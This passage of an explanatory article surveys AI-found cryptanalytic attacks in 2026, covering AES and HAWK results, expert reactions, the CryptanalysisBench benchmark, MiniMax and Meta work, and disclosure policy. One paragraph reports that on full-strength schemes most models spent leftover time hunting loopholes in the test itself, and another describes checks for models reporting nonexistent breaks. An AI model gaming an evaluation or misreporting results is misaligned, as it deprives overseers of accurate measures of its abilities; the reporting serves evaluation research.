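Aumasson expects AES and other symmetric ciphers to remain secure against language models. He argues that most public-key schemes have a clean mathematical structure that lets designers prove things about them but also gives attackers something to exploit. Designers of symmetric ciphers try to remove such structure. His example is the hash function BLAKE3, a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations with no simpler description. He quotes Green, who compares designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Green doubts that many more hours of intelligent work would untangle such a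 cipher.

AES fits this description less well than BLAKE3 does, because its S-box has a short formula. The Möbius bridge exploits that formula across only one S-box, but that is enough to disprove any claim that symmetric ciphers have no useful structure. Over several rounds, the affine map and column mixing break up the simple pattern that inversion leaves. In the model's own tests, the cross-ratio showed no recognisable pattern after three rounds.

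People have tried to use the formula against the whole cipher before. In 2002, Courtois and Pieprzyk described AES-128 with 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknown bits. They proposed a method for solving such systems and hoped it would break AES-256. In 2005, Cid and Leurent found that the method, as published, was not an efficient way to solve the AES equations.

Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored so thoroughly that models are unlikely to discover entirely new classes of attack. The AES project is consistent with this, since the model failed to find a new family of attacks and succeeded by improving an old one. However, the 2013 attack also belonged to a well-studied family, and no one found the bridge for thirteen years.

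Another obstacle, in his view, is that cryptanalysts often find patterns by experiment, and a model would have to design, run and interpret those experiments. This looks like his weakest argument, because the agent that found the cross-ratio idea ran a series of experiments in 19 minutes and traced two misleading results to their causes.

His last argument is the long record of failed attacks, most of them unpublished. He also cites Claude Mythos Preview's failure to find a stronger attack, which he thinks may be more significant than the attack it did find. That failure is weak evidence for AES's security, because the search lasted only about a week and the published prompts asked for attacks on shortened versions of the cipher, not on all ten rounds.

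In the same post, Aumasson predicted more broadly that language models "won't break any of the established cryptographic schemes". Four months later, the December disclosures cast serious doubt on that prediction for public-key cryptography. They are more consistent with his narrower argument about symmetric ciphers, because the weaknesses seem to be in the algorithms with the most mathematical structure.

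A general breakthrough in mathematics could in principle affect AES too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in late November that models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Finding an AES key is such a problem, since an attacker can check a key with one or two encryptions. A fast, practical method for all such problems would break AES and almost everything else in cryptography. But a proof that such methods exist might only yield one far too slow to use, and the rumours have not led to a usable method.

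Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for models that are better at cryptanalysis. They say in a joint statement that AI is advancing quickly and that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to respond. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

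## What does the result show about AI in cryptanalysis?

Anthropic wrote that its models can "perform cryptographic research at the level of top experts". Outside cryptographers accepted the AES attack as real progress, but some thought it mattered much less than the attack on the signature scheme HAWK, which the company published the same day.

In Cryptography Engineering, Green called the AES attack a "modest constant-factor improvement" and "much, much less interesting" than the one on HAWK. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, Callas (2026) wrote that the AES attack was "not really a big deal" because it covers only some of the rounds and needs 2^105 blocks of data. Aumasson thought new results on AES were so rare that this one was noteworthy however it was found, but he gave more weight to the model's failure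 to find a stronger attack.

Green and Callas were mostly judging the attack by its effect on security, which is nil. Its difficulty is a better guide to what models can do, so Aumasson's point counts for more here. The previous fastest seven-round attack had gone unbeaten for thirteen years. This one success supports Anthropic's claim for this problem, but it doesn't show that a model can work at that level reliably. Green finds that current models help with research up to a certain point and then suddenly become useless, although he senses that point moving further out.

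### HAWK

A digital signature lets anyone check who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. HAWK's designers wanted signatures that would withstand quantum computers and still be short and fast to compute. In May 2026, NIST selected HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round of a process to choose new signature standards.

HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the scheme starts with a highly structured lattice and hides it through a transformation. To find the key, an attacker has to work out how the hidden lattice matches the original.

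Earlier researchers had proved that certain symmetries of the lattice, meaning ways of mapping it onto itself, would reveal the key. They had not settled whether an attacker could find one efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Claude Mythos Preview found that an attacker can, by looking for the shortest vector in another, public lattice. Straznickas and Weis (2026), both Anthropic researchers, show that recovering a key then comes down to solving shortest-vector problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in the version's name, so 129 dimensions for HAWK-256. The time needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with the dimension, so lowering the dimension saves a great deal of work, but the attack still takes exponential time.

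HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that its designers published as a challenge. Anthropic puts the work needed to recover its key at 2^38, about 67 million times less than the expected 2^64. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the recovery took about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The larger HAWK-512 is still impractical to break. Its designers aimed for 128 bits of security, and Aumasson reads the paper as leaving at most 108 bits and, more speculatively, as few as 81.

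The designers could have restored the intended security by roughly doubling the key size, but the scheme would have lost the efficiency that made it attractive. They withdrew it the day after the announcement, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that they had pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far".

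Thomas Espitau, head of research at the cryptography company PQShield, told Live Science that this might be the most significant cryptanalytic result of the year. He also said the model had supplied the last piece of a puzzle other researchers had been putting together. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack with one of HAWK's designers, thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. He thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step.

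Cong Ling, whose group had also been attacking HAWK, drew a bolder conclusion in a message to a NIST forum: "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Saarinen, 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, an August workshop talk). Ling's group had lost out to AI twice. Its first attack halved the dimension of a related lattice problem, but Anthropic's went further. Its second, published in June, relied on four unproven assumptions. If they held, it would have broken HAWK in polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow only moderately as the keys got longer.

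Saarinen spent two days trying to implement that second attack with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The attack makes random guesses until one succeeds. The success rate was expected to fall slowly as the dimension grew. But when Saarinen doubled the dimension from 8 to 16, a quantity that determines how rarely a guess succeeds rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption and concluded that the attack does not run in polynomial time. Models helped refute this attack on HAWK a few weeks before Anthropic published another that worked.

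In both the HAWK and AES attacks, the model added a missing step to a method that experts had developed over years, and people reached a related result within days. On these two problems, the model had got about as far as the leading researchers. The people guiding it were not specialists and gave it little technical guidance, and each attack cost about $100,000.

### Other weakened ciphers

After the first two results, Anthropic tried the model on more algorithms. Its announcement describes five other improvements:

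| Algorithm | Rounds attacked | Best published attack | The model's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 work | under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | over 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | practical key recovery, no figures given |
| Salsa20 | not stated | not stated | less than 10 times better |
| Poseidon | not stated | not stated | less than 10 times better |
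| SHA-1 | not stated | not stated | less than 10 times better |

Salsa20 is a stream cipher, and Poseidon and SHA-1 are hash functions, which condense data of any length into a short value.

The LEA attack is a much larger advance than the AES one because it turns an impossible attack into one that anyone with a desktop computer could run. Anthropic had not yet worked out exactly how much data the LEA attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover than others, or how well it extends to 14 rounds.

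The Serpent attack does not reduce that cipher's security margin. By 2000, researchers had already attacked nine of Serpent's 32 rounds, which gave it a safety factor of 3.56, but they could not run those attacks. The model made an attack on fewer rounds practical.

Anthropic published full papers on AES and HAWK with the announcement, but only these short descriptions of the other five. The descriptions don't explain the methods, so outsiders can't use them to check the claims. Anthropic said it hoped to release the details "in the near future".

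AES has had far more attention than LEA, and the model's gain on it was far smaller. This roughly fits an argument that Faux, the cryptographer at Arqit, made to Live Science. She was more interested in a model that could do solid, roughly expert work on the thousands of ciphers nobody has had time to examine than in one that could beat the best specialist on a single problem. She estimated that perhaps a few dozen people seriously study any one post-quantum candidate, so she thought the HAWK attack mostly showed how little review such candidates get.

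### A test with 191 targets

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests Faux's idea more systematically. The researchers collected 191 cryptographic schemes and asked AI agents to break them. Most of the schemes are entries in four NIST competitions, including 15 from the competition that chose AES. The researchers include Nasr and Carlini and come from ETH Zurich, other universities and Anthropic.

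An agent gets the scheme's source code and a limited amount of time to write a program that attacks the scheme without further help. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow, such as encrypting a chosen message. The attack then runs again with new secrets. A recovered key or forged message is either right or wrong. But an agent that has to tell which of two messages the scheme encrypted could guess correctly half the time, so it must win at least 17 of 20 games, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

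For 49 of the schemes, people had already published practical attacks. For the other 142, the researchers generally knew of none, so they also made three weaker versions of each, for instance by removing rounds or shortening keys. The table gives the percentage that each model broke in at least one of two attempts:

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
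|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical attack known | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Mythos 5 is a later version of the model that found the AES attack. The researchers could not test two other new models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

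The last row makes the models look better at cryptanalysis than they were. Together they broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those breaks exploited programming errors in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only two exploited a flaw in the scheme's design. Some of the successes on weakened versions also relied on mistakes the researchers made when scaling a scheme down.

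One of the two real flaws was in SpoC, a cipher for small devices, which also detects tampering. SpoC normally scrambles its internal state before it handles any data, but one version skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who sends one empty message and one short one learns the whole state after a single scrambling step, and can reverse that step to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, and the researchers knew of no earlier description of it.

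Mythos 5 alone found the other flaw, in a key-exchange scheme called KINDI. The usual defence against tampered ciphertexts is to re-encrypt the decrypted message and check that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and offered a proof that the scheme was safe without it. The proof assumed that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could decrypt to the same key, and used this to recover the secret decryption key.

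A model might do well on the 49 older schemes because it remembers the published attacks. To test this, the researchers examined AIMer, a signature scheme whose attack appeared in May 2026, after the tested models' stated training cutoffs. The attack assumes that someone has used one secret with many different public settings, and it gets harder as the number of settings falls. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded with no limit on the number of settings, and Mythos 5 succeeded with only 25. None succeeded with 15, and none rediscovered the stronger of the two methods in the paper. The models could therefore devise their own attacks but did not match the best human work on this scheme.

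When the models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program, often because they had handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. On full-strength schemes that looked secure, most of them used their remaining time to look for loopholes in the test itself. Opus 4.8, the exception, built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and then conceded.

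Seven-round AES is on the benchmark's list of long-term targets, with the 2013 attack's time of 2^99 as the record to beat. But the benchmark scores only attacks that can be run, so the new seven-round attack would score zero. It measures a different skill from the one that produced the Möbius bridge, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model could find a similar improvement. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) called the benchmark and the attacks early results, but "definitely something to watch".

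### MiniMax and Meta

By December 2026, at least two other AI companies had published attacks that their models helped find. In November, MiniMax, a Chinese company, ran an unreleased model on the 142 harder schemes, using the same set-up as Fluri and colleagues.

Two results from MiniMax's model show how much models had improved since July. The hash function Blender and the key-exchange scheme LOCKER were among the ten schemes that earlier models had beaten only through programming errors, but MiniMax's model broke the designs themselves. For Blender-256, it found collisions (pairs of messages with the same hash) in at most 2.3 seconds on one processor core. For LOCKER, it first repaired the faulty code, then reduced the memory needed for the underlying calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds. It also produced the first collisions in Waterfall-256,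 another hash function, in less than a twentieth of a second.

MiniMax also attacked a set of public challenges based on McEliece, an encryption scheme that hides messages with error-correcting codes. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that it recovered 94 private keys, 55 of which had no published solution. Saarinen had already used AI to develop a method for such challenges by August. His method solved one rated at 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop, while the hardest solved by the contest's 2024 deadline was rated at 83 bits. The ratings assume a brute-force search, and his method works only for certain parameters, so these successes don't apply to the versions of McEliece proposed for real use. MiniMax's papers also include an attack on a shortened version of the block cipher ARADI, but none on AES, RSA or the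 hash function SHA-256.

Meta's work is closer to the attack on AES. Its researchers spent several weeks using AI models to test AEGIS-128L, a fast cipher built from AES rounds. The cipher scrambles its starting values in ten rounds before it encrypts anything. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that the models found a statistical pattern in the output after four of these rounds, using 65,536 encryptions. The best earlier result reached two rounds and needed every permitted input. A second test, which looks at part of the cipher's internal state, reached six rounds with about four billion encryptions, no further than earlier work. Both tests let the attacker choose an input that outsiders cannot control in real systems. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

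*Meta用AI测试AEGIS-128L加密算法* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Meta guarded against false results. The researchers first gave the models the full cipher to see whether the models would report a nonexistent break. After the models had studied the weakened version, a different model checked for mistakes and overturned four claims. The researchers then ran independent reviews. The first wrongly rejected a correct result, and two later ones reinstated it.

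Meta also found that the choice of which input positions to vary greatly affected the attack, while a standard automated tool gave the same result for every choice. The company asked whether some published security assessments measure the strength of a cipher or only the limits of the tools. The same question applies to seven-round AES. Derbez and Fouque's computer search found no faster attack on it partly because their tool ignored the S-box's formula, which Claude Mythos Preview used.

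Anthropic's later work has moved into public-key cryptography, where an internal model found a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the current post-quantum standards remain secure.

### Who should learn of an attack first?

Anthropic showed HAWK's designers the attack on their scheme in June, at least four weeks before publication. It also gave the US government and companies in the industry advance copies of its findings and discussed the implications with them. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, Anthropic said independent cryptographers had reviewed the AES attack. Two of the six people thanked in the paper, Dunkelman and Ronen, also wrote *CryptanalysisBench* with Nasr and Carlini, so they were not entirely independent of the company's researchers.

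Early notice mattered little for AES, because nobody had to change anything. An attack that broke a cipher in use would be much harder to handle. Someone who finds a software bug can tell the program's makers, wait some weeks for a fix and then publish. Fluri and colleagues point out that a flaw in a cryptographic algorithm affects every system that uses it, and that replacing an algorithm built into hardware and protocols takes years. Such a flaw can also expose messages sent long before. Publishing early would help attackers, while waiting until everyone had switched could mean keeping the attack secret for a decade.

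Anthropic raised this problem in July but did not propose a procedure. It wrote that researchers should consider in advance how to respond, and that universities, governments and industry would all need to contribute. It also said it would hold an academic workshop on language models in security and cryptography research.

The December disclosures about public-key cryptography were the first large test, and other organisations began to act on the warning without knowing the details. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* that NIST is considering retiring older algorithms sooner. Google plans to stop Chrome from trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, the elliptic curve that Schneier had heard was broken.

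Secrecy of this kind works only while nobody else can find the same attack. Two groups improved the 2013 AES attack in closely related ways at almost the same time, and the two companies separately found the weaknesses behind the December warnings. Saarinen also objects to leaving such decisions to the companies that control the strongest models. He compares their restrictions to the US government's attempts in the 1990s to limit the spread of cryptography, and argues that researchers need powerful open models to find weaknesses and prove new schemes secure.
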